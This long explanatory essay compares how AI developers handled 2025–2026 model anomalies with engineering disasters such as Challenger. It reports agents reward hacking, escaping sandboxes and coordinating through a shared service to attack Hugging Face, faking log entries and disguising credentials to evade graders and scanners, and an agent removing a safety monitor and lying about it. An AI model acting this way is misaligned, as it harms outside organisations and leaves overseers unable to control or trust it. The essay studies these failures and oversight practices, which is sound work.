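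The questions also rely on some hindsight, since they come mostly from cases with known outcomes. A fairer test would give engineers a random sample of old anomaly reports, with the outcomes removed, and check whether they could use the questions to identify the dangerous ones.

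## Unexpected behavior in AI systems in 2025 and 2026 and how developers responded

AI developers have published a long series of anomaly reports since the summer of 2026, and nobody knows yet which of them, if any, describe precursors. METR, a research organization that tests AI models, has counted 44 cases in which large developers' agents escaped from tests, fabricated results or did things their users had not wanted, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. (An agent is an AI model connected to software that lets it act, for example by running commands or browsing the web, through many steps without a person approving each one.)

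Most of the serious reports come from hacking tests in which developers had deliberately switched off safeguards. They are therefore weaker evidence of what customers experience than the same behavior during office work would be. In some of those tests, somebody had also left an internet connection open by mistake.

### Training that rewards cheating

Developers train agents partly by reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task many times, an automated grader scores each attempt, and training makes the higher-scoring behavior more likely. Reward hacking occurs when the model earns a high score without doing the task the designers intended.

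In its August 2026 technical report on the break-in at Hugging Face, OpenAI gives two examples from training. One agent had to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original. It found a way to access the original, copied it and earned the reward. Another agent had to set a social media post to a particular time but had no control for doing so. It took over the machine and changed the time from there, and the grader rewarded that too.

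Impossible tasks are especially good at teaching this. Suppose that honest work earns the reward with probability $h$ and cheating earns it with probability $c$. Roughly speaking, training favors cheating when

$$c > h.$$

If honest work succeeds 60 percent of the time and cheating succeeds 5 percent of the time, the model learns to work honestly. On an impossible task, honest work never succeeds, so even a cheat that works once in a thousand tries succeeds more often.

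Anthropic has struggled with unexpected behavior in its models since at least early 2025, when it noticed only late in training that Claude Sonnet 3.7 tended to hack its rewards. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes later problems. In February 2026, staff discarded three days of training on a model called Mythos Preview after it started writing notes to a "reviewer" whom nobody had mentioned and adding excessive disclaimers, which earned it a reward meant for honesty. In April, Anthropic froze its training environments for about a month, flagged more than 10 percent of them for faults, including reward hacking and broken tasks, and reinstated them after repairs. But human reviewers sometimes dismissed automated flags as false positives, which left flawed environments in training too long.

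Anthropic then trained a model on 80 environments that earlier models had hacked or that reviewers had found hackable. In simulations, this model broke out of its sandbox (an isolated computing environment), attacked imaginary outside companies and tampered with its own scoring. Neither the same model before this training nor several of Anthropic's public models went as far. This is good evidence that rewarding cheating can produce such behavior. It doesn't show how much harm a normal training mix does, because Anthropic picked these environments for their flaws.

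### A research model that kept trying

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a problem that arose when the company's staff used a model built to work alone for very long periods, which had already disproved a well-known conjecture in geometry. Staff gave it the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. They told it to post its results only to Slack, a workplace chat service, but under the contest's own instructions, entrants post on GitHub, a public site. The sandbox should have prevented public posting, but the model spent an hour looking for a weakness, found one and posted its entry publicly. Earlier models had given up when the sandbox blocked them.

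The post did little harm and contained a useful training method. OpenAI quickly closed the post, but other contestants had already seen it, and at least six later record entries cited it.

In another case, the model tried to recover other systems' private solutions to a problem. When a scanner blocked it, it disguised a credential so the scanner would not recognize it, and told the user what it was doing. OpenAI blamed the model's persistence, and also found that its models were worse at remembering instructions during long runs. OpenAI paused access, built new tests from the incidents, and added a monitor that tracks the whole task and can interrupt it, then restored limited access.

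When OpenAI replayed some of the earlier situations with the new safeguards, they caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI rated all the missed actions as low severity. One of these was a command that would have killed every process the model could kill on the machine it was using, but the command timed out. The low rating may be fair because only one machine was at risk, but the timeout was luck and would be a poor reason for the rating.

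OpenAI published this account on July 20, 2026, and reported no serious circumvention of safeguards since restoring access several weeks earlier. That day, its security staff found evidence that agents in a separate test had broken into another company's systems.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

Hugging Face hosts AI models and datasets for other organizations. OpenAI had been running ExploitGym, which tests whether a model can find and exploit flaws in software. OpenAI expected each agent to work alone in a sandbox without internet access. But the agents could fetch software packages from a shared internal service, and they used that service to leave messages for each other and to get out of their sandboxes.

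The first message dates from May 12. An agent in a training run could not get a file it needed, so it left a note on the shared service asking other agents to upload it. OpenAI's staff then noticed related trouble three times before the attack:

| When staff noticed | What agents had done | What staff did |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Around May 26 | Exchanged notes and reached the internet without permission | An internal team observed some of this |
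| June 27 | Probed the internal network during an ExploitGym run | On-call staff traced it to the run and advised that it need not stop |
| July 5 | Taken administrator control of the shared service, which then stopped working | OpenAI took the service offline, closed the routes it had found and reported a flaw to the vendor |

The rebuilt service came online early on July 6, and the tests resumed the next day. Less than 47 hours after the rebuild, agents reached the internet again by another route. Between July 11 and 13, they ran commands on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, took credentials and downloaded four private code repositories.

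OpenAI concedes that, with hindsight, some early signals could have triggered an earlier response. But staff hardly needed hindsight to see a problem on June 27, when those investigating found that agents that were supposed to be isolated were using the shared service as a message board and as a way across the network. This clearly violated the design. Staff couldn't easily have known how far the agents would go, and OpenAI says that even after July 5, the leaders responsible for incident response didn't realize the message board mattered.

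Hugging Face announced on July 16 that it had been broken into. OpenAI contacted it the next day as a worried customer. Two days later, agents attacking OpenAI's own systems set off an alarm. The agents read 956 stored secrets there, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). In the agents' files, responders found credentials that Hugging Face had already replaced after its break-in. OpenAI made this public on July 21.

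#### What the agents were after

Three outside researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices studying the attack on Hugging Face. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 1,200 agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack. One agent assigned hundreds of tasks to others.

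The agents had worked out how to generate the secret codes that would prove they had solved their tasks. But they assumed that the grader would also read the record of their work and disqualify any agent that had got its code by cheating. About 700 agents took part in attacking Hugging Face, mainly to learn how the grader worked. As far as the researchers could tell, OpenAI had never built the check that the agents were trying to get around.

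OpenAI's account differs from this in two places. It describes the agents as looking for solutions online, while Wijk and colleagues think they were more interested in the grader than in answer keys. OpenAI also reports that it saw attempts to manipulate the record of the agents' actions, but that none affected the logs its graders and monitors receive. The researchers found that in about 7 percent of the records they evaluated, agents had successfully faked small parts by making one command look like another. Both statements could be true if the faked commands didn't change the underlying logs. But someone who read only OpenAI's account would probably trust the records more.

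OpenAI attributes the incident to a "rare and unexpected confluence of events": impossible tasks, persistent models and messages from other agents. The ingredients were not rare. No model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks in the test, and 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board came from those 198. An unsolved task was therefore

$$\frac{0.93/198}{0.07/700} \approx 47$$

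times as likely to come up there as a solved one. OpenAI had trained the main model involved to be persistent and to collaborate with other agents. It also found that the model's tendency to probe the systems around it had increased during one of its training runs.

The outside investigation can't show how well OpenAI handled the warnings, because the May incidents and OpenAI's own response were out of scope. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI asked the researchers to look only at July 7 to 13. The researchers say the permitted period was June 26 to July 13, though they concentrated on the later part. OpenAI could also redact non-public information, although the researchers say they noted any redaction that was important to their conclusions. The account of what staff knew in May and June therefore comes from OpenAI's own report.

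#### What OpenAI changed in August

OpenAI stopped all training and use of the main model on July 25. In August it announced that it had also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* links the pause to the break-in and to early evidence that OpenAI's next model, Astra, might reach the "Critical" level for hacking ability in the company's safety framework. The largest planned training run stayed on hold longer.

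OpenAI also expanded the monitors that read what its models write while they work. A severe alert now pages staff at any hour, and OpenAI expects them to pause the activity if they can't conclusively rule out a real problem within 30 minutes. OpenAI says this system would have paged its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This is encouraging but not a hard test, because OpenAI expanded the system after learning what the agents had done. The June 27 alert had also reached people who could have stopped the run.

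OpenAI's best evidence about how its models behave for customers comes from a different experiment, in which it reran the hacking test with the instructions and software it uses in its commercial products. The tendency to compromise outside systems dropped by up to a factor of 100 or more. These preliminary results suggest that the original test setup caused much of the behavior.

### Anthropic's misconfigured tests

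Two days after OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic began searching its own records, and on July 30 it reported that Claude models had broken into three organizations. In a later assessment, Anthropic added a fourth incident, from January 2026. All four happened during tests built by the same outside partner. According to the prompts, Claude had no internet access, but a mistake in the setup had left the connection open.

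- Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package in a public software library. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used credentials from one of them to get into a security company's database.
- Claude Opus 4.7 recognized that its target was a real company but assumed that attacking it was part of the exercise, because it shared a name with the fictional target. It downloaded user data and deleted records.
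- An internal research model spent a long time testing whether the internet was real, and concluded that it was inside a replica of the entire internet. After breaking into outside accounts, it realized its mistake and stopped.
- An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into real systems after it had been unable to abort its task.

In July, Anthropic described the first three incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models kept writing that they were in a simulation. It later withdrew that explanation, after researchers reran Mythos 5 from various points in the incident with different evidence. Clearer signs that the internet was real made the model more likely to mention possible harm, but it kept attacking until the proof was unambiguous. When the researchers showed fresh copies of the model the same computer output without the earlier context, the copies were much more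 likely to recognize a real system.

Anthropic calls this biased reasoning, and lists recklessness as a second fault. The simulation story could explain away nearly any new sign of danger, much as the flares did in the fialuridine trials. Anthropic also accepted the story at first, but now says it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed "based solely on what Claude said it believed".

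The research model decided to stop its attack, but it continued in most of the reruns. Anthropic thinks the original decision may just have been luck.

It then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as severe. The four incidents involved seven runs, or about one in 69 million. As with NASA's 112 flights, that is the wrong denominator, because only a run with an open internet connection and a reason to attack something could have produced such an incident. Only 9.2 million of the transcripts showed even superficial signs of internet access.

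Anthropic paused hacking tests of unreleased models by outside partners, briefly paused its own tests, and suspended its riskier training environments for several weeks. According to Nolan (2026), it was the second of the leading labs to reveal such a pause. By August 31 the tests and most of the training had resumed. Partners must now check that a task can be solved before they run it. They must also tell the model "You should not access the internet", where they might previously have written "You do not have internet access". The new wording still forbids access if someone has left the connection open.

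### Tests on the live internet

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, reported on August 4 that Mythos 5 had taken a series of unauthorized actions online. The institute had deliberately given the model internet access for a hacking test, so a misconfiguration can't explain what happened. Meta also disclosed that summer that one of its models had hacked real systems during pre-release testing, according to Axios.

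The case involving Google's technology came in October from an outside company, Trajectory Labs. To see what agents would do with an impossible task, the company told them to obtain the official answers to nonexistent problems from FrontierMath, a mathematics test run by the research group Epoch AI. It also told them never to give up. About 40 agents started probing Epoch's real website for administrators' credentials and private records, and some posed as Epoch employees. When the researchers moved the experiment to a copy of the site, some agents noticed and returned to the real one.

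Epoch set up a decoy and a channel for the agents to message its staff. In three hours, it logged 36,411 requests and 487 messages. These details come from AndreyEx's *Gemini AI-агенты обходили защиту и атаковали реальный сайт*, which relays a BleepingComputer report. Trajectory Labs identified the model as Gemini 4 Argon, but Epoch could not independently confirm this.

Trajectory Labs had set out to provoke extreme persistence, so the agents' persistence is weak evidence about how Gemini behaves with sensible instructions. The attack on a real website is more worrying, because nobody had told the agents to hack anything.

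### Ordinary use

The evidence from ordinary use is thinner, and the failures are mostly smaller. TechRadar's *'I leaked secrets': An AI agent confessed to its own data leak* describes a coding assistant that an engineer had asked to review software changes. Following the project's instructions, the assistant opened a file to get one access key. The file also held production passwords, and the assistant sent all of its contents to an outside AI service in ten sessions over three weeks. When the file was missing from a new copy of the project, the assistant collected other credentials from the computer instead. It then admitted the leak and recommended replacing the passwords.

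NordLayer, the security company that observed this, has products to sell, and one case can't show how often such leaks happen. The assistant was also following instructions that pointed it to a file full of secrets. Knowing that the leak happened ten times is still useful because each session on its own probably looked like a routine code review.

In a more serious case, an agent running on GPT-6 Astra removed a safety monitor during programming work inside OpenAI and then lied about it, according to The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI goes offline; agents still talk via CPU cache*, which summarizes press reports from October.

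### Measurements that depend on the model's cooperation

A bridge doesn't behave differently because engineers are measuring it. AI models sometimes do, which makes the measurements themselves a source of anomalies.

METR expresses a model's ability as a time horizon, which is the time a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. For GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the Hugging Face attack, METR's estimates ranged from 11 hours to more than 270, depending on how it counted cheating. Suppose a model completes 40 percent of a set of day-long tasks honestly and cheats to pass another 20 percent. Its success rate is 40 percent if cheating counts as failure and 60 percent if it counts as success, so its horizon is less than a day by the first method and more than a day by the second. Neither is clearly right, because nobody knows how many of the tasks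 it cheated on it could have done honestly.

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that somebody is probably testing it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model never misbehaves when it recognizes a test, misbehaves one time in ten otherwise, and recognizes nine tests out of ten. Testers will see it misbehave in

$$0.1 \times 0.1 = 1\%$$

of their tests, while its users may see ten times as much. More tests of the same kind would only measure the 1 percent more precisely. Looking like a test is then one of the conditions that define the tested range, and it is a condition that real use doesn't share.

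The Anthropic incidents suggest that believing an environment is simulated can also make a model behave worse. Mythos 5 attacked real systems while insisting that they were simulated. Anthropic later built a simulated version of a misconfigured hacking test, in which Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 percent of the time. Two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, did so about 30 percent of the time, but only after correctly stating that the environment was simulated. On the real internet, that rate might fall to almost nothing, or it might not change if the models concluded that the internet was simulated too.

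Developers read a model's chain of thought, the text it writes while working through a problem, to work out why it did something and, increasingly, to detect misbehavior as it happens. The text is often informative. In the Hugging Face attack, the agents wrote explicitly about their attempts to deceive the grader. But one of Anthropic's monitors would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the model's reasoning convinced the monitor too that nothing was real. Anthropic had also accidentally trained on the chain of thought in some runs, which it tries to avoid because a model might learn to hide its reasoning. OpenAI reported that Astra's reasoning had become harder to monitor, and the company's main alarm after the Hugging Face attack depends on that reasoning staying readable.

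### Late discoveries and the September pause

The time between an incident and its disclosure varied from days to months:

| Incident | When it happened in 2026 | When it became public | Delay |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Early Claude Opus 4.6 attacks real systems | January | September | About 8 months |
| Earliest of Anthropic's first three incidents | April | July 30 | 3 to 4 months |
| OpenAI model gets into an Australian Medicare portal | June | September | About 3 months |
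| OpenAI agents break into Hugging Face | July 11–13 | July 21 | 8 days |
| OpenAI model reaches an outside chatbot | September 20 | Late September | About a week or less |

Most of Anthropic's delay came from not noticing the incidents. Once it started looking, it published the first three within a week. The Office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US House of Representatives, complained in a letter to Anthropic that nothing in the company's answers suggests its own systems would have caught them. The complaint seems fair, because Anthropic began searching only after OpenAI's disclosure and missed the January case on its first pass.

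OpenAI's handling of the Australian incident was at least part of the problem. Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologized that the company's models had accessed Australian government sites and admitted that the company had not responded properly, according to The Geek's *OpenAI отключила прямой доступ к интернету для моделей на время обучения*.

OpenAI found more old cases as it reviewed its records. In October it disclosed four more incidents, involving financial, medical and government data (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*). OpenAI rated two of them "critical" and had taken months to discover or disclose them. By late October it had told more than 100 organizations about unauthorized activity by its agents.

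On September 20, a model in a training environment that was supposed to be offline used a configuration error to reach an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped training again, pausing work on its most capable models for 11 days. During the pause, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which in internal tests had not reliably stayed within what it was authorized to do.

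OpenAI used the pause to have teams of agents try to break out of its own systems. After the Hugging Face incident, it had cut most of the connections between its training environments and the internet but kept a few for services such as logging and authentication. The agents found flaws in almost all of these services, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks*. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that, according to OpenAI, none of the routes to the internet it had found was both trivial to use and hidden from its monitors. This assurance is narrow because it does not rule out routes that are difficult to use or routes that the monitors would notice too late.

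OpenAI resumed training on October 1 but didn't announce this until October 23. Its most advanced models now train without internet access, on a stored copy of parts of the web. This change goes further than the earlier repairs because it removes the connection instead of blocking the latest route to it.

Outsiders have only partly checked OpenAI's defenses. On October 22, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organization, reported that a pilot review earlier in the year had found several new weaknesses. One could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the two organizations it had fixed all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

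OpenAI says it will keep this training offline until better safeguards "justify broader internet access". Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* notes that the company has not said what those safeguards would be.

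## Whether AI developers are normalizing anomalies

OpenAI decided to train its best models offline after two earlier fixes had failed to keep its agents off the internet. The company seems to have learned from its mistakes, but it may also have got used to its agents escaping and responded late.

Some people who accuse the AI industry of normalizing deviance mean that users and vendors come to trust unreliable output because nothing has gone badly wrong yet. Others mean that developers come to accept misbehavior in their own models. The evidence for the two accusations is quite different.

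### Trust that grows while nobody attacks

In an essay in December 2025, the security researcher Johann Rehberger argued that companies let AI models take actions that matter even though the models don't follow instructions consistently, and that companies check a little less each time this goes well. The danger is greatest with prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page or an email and an AI agent that reads the text obeys them. The programmer Simon Willison discussed the essay in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI* (2025) and asked whether anyone would care before prompt injection caused a headline-grabbing loss.

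A record without incidents is little evidence of how well a firm's AI agents resist attacks, because it may only mean that nobody has tried. Suppose attackers target one task in 100,000 and succeed half the time. A firm that runs 10,000 tasks then has a 95 percent chance of seeing no successful attack. If attackers become a hundred times as active, the same firm should expect five successful attacks in the same number of tasks, even though its agents are no worse at resisting them.

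Rehberger and Willison don't measure how much less people now check what agents do. Vendors also rely on more than the lack of serious incidents so far. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) reports that the model resisted prompt injection better than its predecessor in tests. Willison also describes normalization as ignoring safety protocols, which is closer to rule-breaking than Vaughan meant. His concern doesn't depend on the term, though, and a user who stops reading what an agent does may never have had a protocol to ignore.

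### What the developers had written down

Barkett and colleagues argue at length that AI developers are normalizing anomalies, but they concede that the departures of safety researchers and the revisions of safety policies also fit organizations that are learning under difficult conditions. The engineering disasters suggest a stricter test, which is to ask whether the behavior violated a written expectation, whether people then relaxed the limit and cited past safety as the reason, and whether they kept using the system before they knew the cause or used it outside its tested range.

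The behavior violated written expectations. OpenAI had meant its hacking agents to work alone and offline, and Anthropic had written in its prompts that there was no internet access.

In another, less dramatic violation, Anthropic's filters against help with biological weapons did not run for 11 months, between May 2025 and April 2026, on the platforms where contractors give feedback on its models. About 50,000 vetted contractors held 133 million conversations there, according to *Anthropic 11 месяцев принимала чаты с отключёнными фильтрами биооружия* (2026). A setting meant only for employees had turned off both the filters and the logging, so no system monitored the traffic. Anthropic later used a model to search the transcripts. The model flagged 1,197, of which 757 came from Anthropic's own teams, and the company found no clear malicious use.

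This was not normalization, because people can't get used to a fault they haven't noticed. But it weakens any argument that a system is safe because no problems have been recorded. Anthropic had not considered these platforms as a source of risk in its February 2026 risk report, much as NASA's safety office counted flights without pictures as flights without foam loss. Anthropic sensibly concluded that other problems it doesn't know about are now more likely.

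### Limits that moved

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy sets out the safeguards the company should have as its models become more capable. In February 2026, version 3.0 of the policy dropped the company's pledge to pause development if those safeguards were inadequate. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Anthropic argues that the world may be less safe if careful developers stop while careless ones continue.

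That argument may be correct, but it makes the company's restraint depend on its rivals. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), points out that Anthropic can change the new policy at any time, so outsiders mostly have to trust it. Compared with NASA, the change is less like accepting a burned O-ring than like abolishing the launch constraint. Anthropic did not say that some particular misbehavior had turned out to be harmless. It removed a rule that would have forced it to stop. (It did pause some of its training that summer anyway, without the pledge.)

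In August, Anthropic also narrowed its threshold for biological weapons from models that significantly help attackers to only those that functionally replace scarce human expertise. In its June system card for Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic had written that the model without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". This sounds very close to the old threshold, although Anthropic judged at the time that the model had not crossed it.

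If developers were normalizing the danger, one would expect them to move a limit just as a model approached it. But the new wording could also describe the danger more accurately. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 (2026) says that the scarcity of expert talent is what limits the development of novel weapons. In *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), Mowshowitz accepts this as the main scenario but worries about considering only that scenario. He would prefer companies to honor a threshold even when they think that crossing it "should not count", because people rushing to release a model tend to rationalize.

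Barkett and colleagues suggest a way to tell learning from normalization. Changes to developers' policies should follow new safety information if the developers are learning, but follow competitive events and make the rules more permissive if they are normalizing. By this test, the February change looks like normalization, since competitors are the stated reason for it. Timing alone is weak evidence, because rivals release models so often that nearly every revision will come soon after a competitive event. Barkett and colleagues propose coding the whole history of these policies but have not done so.

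### From "very low" to "low"

Anthropic regularly rates the risk that misaligned models (models that behave in ways their developers did not intend) will contribute to a catastrophe. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) gave the first rating. Later ratings appear in the company's risk reports and in its system cards, which describe new models and the tests run on them.

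| Date | What Anthropic assessed | Rating |
| --- | --- | --- |
| October 2025 | Models in use that summer | Very low, but not fully negligible |
| April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | Very low, but higher than for previous models |
| June 30, 2026 | Claude Sonnet 5 | Very low, but higher than for previous Sonnet models |
| July 24, 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | No new concerns compared with Claude Fable 5, which was very low |
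| August 14, 2026 | Mythos 5 and an internal model, "Model 2" | Low |
| September 1, 2026 | Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 | Low rather than very low |
| September 22, 2026 | Claude Opus 5.5 | Low |

The rating for Opus 5 is the closest to NASA's reasoning. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Opus 5 (2026) compares the new model with Fable 5, which the company had already accepted, as NASA's engineers compared each burned O-ring with the last one. Six days later, Anthropic disclosed that Mythos 5, the same model as Fable 5 with different safeguards, had attacked real systems. The comparison was therefore less reassuring than it had seemed.

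Anthropic then raised its risk rating, citing increased uncertainty after the hacking incidents. NASA's managers rarely did this with the O-rings. According to the August report, quoted in The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the company's arguments "likely still support" a rating of very low.

It may seem odd to raise a risk rating without changing the argument behind it. But the August report is close to what engineers call a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use, and such an argument can be wrong. Anthropic's *Risk Report* of August 2026 makes eight main claims. They divide the risk into parts and treat each part as a product,

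$$R = \sum_i p_i\,h_i\,u_i,$$

where $p_i$ is the probability of one kind of misalignment, $h_i$ the harm it would do and $u_i$ the fraction of that harm that safeguards would fail to prevent.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that dangerous misalignment has a probability of 1 in 100 and that safeguards would miss a tenth of the harm. The product of the two is 1 in 1,000. This relies on the report's first claim, that models are unlikely to be good at acting covertly. If that claim is false, clean test results mean less and monitors catch less, so the two numbers might be 1 in 5 and nine-tenths, which makes 18 percent. A 5 percent chance that the claim is false then gives

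$$0.95 \times 0.001 + 0.05 \times 0.18 \approx 0.01,$$

which is ten times the original figure. So a small doubt about one claim can outweigh everything else in the argument. Anthropic acknowledges that several of its other claims would fail if this one did, and it was right to let uncertainty alone change the rating.

Anthropic released Fable 5.1, a more capable model, 18 days after the risk report, while it was still rating the risk higher than before. This partly resembles NASA's decision in 1982 to move the booster joint to its most serious category and then waive the requirement. The difference is that Anthropic had spent part of the summer repairing its training environments and tests.

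According to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026), Anthropic doesn't plan to release Model 2, a stronger model, but isn't slowing development broadly. The reason for withholding it is unclear. Mowshowitz writes that Anthropic may be acting out of caution, or the model may be a specialized tool. In either case, Anthropic uses it internally.

### Explaining an incident by its circumstances

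Anthropic first blamed its models' hacking incidents mainly on misconfigured tests. The misconfiguration explains how the models reached the internet, but not why they attacked the systems they found there. Lawrence Mulloy's account of the destroyed O-ring on shuttle flight 51-B was similarly incomplete, because it explained that ring's failure without showing that the other rings were safe.

Anthropic went further than Mulloy did at the time, because it reran the incident under different conditions and withdrew its explanation. But it seems to have been slower to notice it had a problem. By Mowshowitz's count, models had unintended internet access 141,006 times in Anthropic's evaluations, and nobody noticed until the review that followed OpenAI's disclosure. He cites this as evidence against the claim in the report that monitoring would reveal serious misbehavior.

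The developers had also used models outside the conditions they had tested. Anthropic says it broadened its alignment tests for Opus 5.5 to cover longer tasks, impossible tasks and scenarios modeled on real incidents. Impossible tasks had helped cause the Hugging Face attack two months earlier. The change is sensible, but it suggests that the tests for earlier models covered these conditions less well.

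Redwood Research's *Risk reports need to address deployment-time spread of misalignment* describes a risk that longer tests before release might miss. Companies assess a model before deploying it, but a model that starts out with mostly benign motivations could develop dangerous ones during use, and these could spread. Redwood considers this the most plausible way for AI systems to become consistently hostile in the near future. Nobody has reported a clear case, but the Hugging Face incident shows that a plan can spread among agents during a run.

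### Evidence that developers still treat anomalies as anomalies

NASA did not ground the shuttle over its O-ring problems until they destroyed Challenger. OpenAI and Anthropic both stopped some of their training in 2026 before any comparable disaster, and OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra. The shelved release is particularly good evidence against normalization because the trouble had appeared only in internal tests, with no public accident involving that model, and OpenAI had a strong commercial reason to release it.

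A pause is good evidence only if something has changed by the time it ends. If a company just waits two weeks and then resumes, the pause has become another routine step in approving the risk. OpenAI attacked its own systems during the September pause and then removed the internet connection, so it did more than wait. Outsiders have not yet confirmed that all of its earlier fixes work.

The companies have also published a lot that makes them look bad. Mowshowitz, who disputes much of Anthropic's reasoning, says he would have expected mistakes at least as serious, but not that the company would disclose them all. Anthropic published a review of the August report that Mythos 5 wrote with access to internal documents. According to the review, the report was mostly candid, but one section was more reassuring than the full record allowed, and the report left out the most informative incident.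 Anthropic called the criticism fair. Mythos 5 is a strange choice of reviewer, since the report is partly about whether anyone should trust it. Still, a company mainly trying to reassure the public would probably have left the review out.

Outside review has been limited. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, say they worked only from the company's internal version of the report and call their review relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed the review but redacted nothing, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions. They could check whether the claims supported the rating, but had no independent way to check whether the records behind the claims were complete, which was the problem with the contractor platforms. The reviewers expect different terms for future reviews.

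OpenAI called for safety cases in September 2026. A safety case can return the burden of proof to the people who want to launch, where Thiokol's Robert Lund thought it belonged. But asking for safety cases is much easier than refusing to release a model without a good one. Barkett and colleagues add that the people with the power to stop a release should be independent of those under pressure to ship it, and that each new generation of models needs its own evidence of safety. Otherwise, a company could use a well-written safety case to justify a release it had already planned.

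### How far the comparison with engineering holds

Any burn on an O-ring was a departure from the shuttle's design, but AI models have no comparable specification. Mowshowitz quotes Anthropic's definition of misalignment, which depends on what a reasonable person would find objectionable if they fully understood the model's internal computation. Anthropic acknowledges in the definition that the tools needed for such understanding may not exist yet. A standard like this can easily drift unnoticed, and it is hard to prove that a company has relaxed it. The problem is much smaller for sandboxes, because whether an agent reached the internet is a yes-or-no question.

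AI testers also deliberately look for bad behavior, whereas NASA didn't launch shuttles to see whether the O-rings would burn. If testers run 100 times as many tests while the rate of misbehavior falls by a factor of ten, they will report ten times as many cases. So METR's count of 44 incidents doesn't show that models are getting worse. This is a good reason not to be alarmed by the totals, but it doesn't apply to the Hugging Face attack, because OpenAI was measuring how well its agents could hack, not testing whether they would escape.

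The boosters flew for years with the same basic joint, while Anthropic published the system cards for Sonnet 5, Opus 5, Fable 5.1 and Opus 5.5 within 12 weeks. Fast replacement lets a developer correct a fault in the next model instead of granting repeated waivers for the same part, but experience with one model may not apply to its successor. The August report lists among its limitations the possibility that capabilities and tendencies "might change suddenly with scale". A company that justifies each model by comparing it with the last can also carry an old mistake forward.

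AI developers' greatest advantage over NASA is that they have far more trials than its 24 flights and can rerun an incident from the middle with one detail changed. By the same arithmetic as for NASA's flights, a million clean runs put a 95 percent upper bound of about three in a million on the failure rate, so a billion runs could still include about 3,000 failures. But if a model, unlike the rubber in NASA's O-rings, can tell when it is being tested, even a million clean runs may be weak evidence of how it behaves in ordinary use.

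Another difference, according to Barkett and colleagues, is that AI developers know much more about these dangers than NASA or Boeing did before their accidents, and publish much of the research on them. This should help, though NASA had the Challenger investigation to learn from and still accepted the foam strikes.

### Do today's anomalies resemble a later disaster?

A developer could respond to every anomaly and still be unprepared if the eventual disaster has a different cause. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute make a similar argument in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They argue that engineers can learn by trial and error only while AI is too weak to overpower them, and that their methods must then work the first time on a system that is strong enough. Fixing misbehavior in today's systems might therefore not prevent the disaster,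 much as engineers at Tacoma Narrows were trying to calm the bridge's vertical waves before a twisting motion destroyed it.

A more dangerous regime is plausible, and a good record with weak models can't rule it out. But some of what developers learn now may still carry over. Agents that hide their actions from a grader are already doing a small version of what Yudkowsky and Soares fear. Farquharson's model was also much weaker than the bridge, yet it showed the same twisting motion.

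Anthropic's August report relies partly on the more hopeful view that warnings lead to correction. It cites experience with earlier models and with models deliberately trained to misbehave, which let researchers check whether their methods would catch the misbehavior. Anthropic says Claude Opus 5.5 is much less likely than recent models to act outside its boundaries or take actions that are hard to reverse. But its *System Card* (2026) also reports that, without the safeguards used in production, Opus 5.5 refused malicious requests less often than any other model in one set of tests.

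Skeptics doubt that many of the anomalies mean much. In *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), Christopher Summerfield and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute compared research on scheming AI with attempts in the 1970s to teach apes language. They warned against relying on anecdotes or reading human traits into behavior. Some of the best-known cases do come from artificial situations. Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) describe models that secretly changed code, helped users commit fraud and mislabeled transcripts, and they state that these were experimental scenarios.

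CSIS's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners* accepts that the most concerning behavior appears only in deliberately constructed stress tests, but finds it more worrying that researchers can neither fully explain the behavior nor reliably prevent it. That is a fair reply about causes, but it doesn't establish how often the behavior would occur in ordinary use, where the evidence is still thin. The 2026 attacks weaken the skeptics' case because they hit real companies, even though the tests were artificial.

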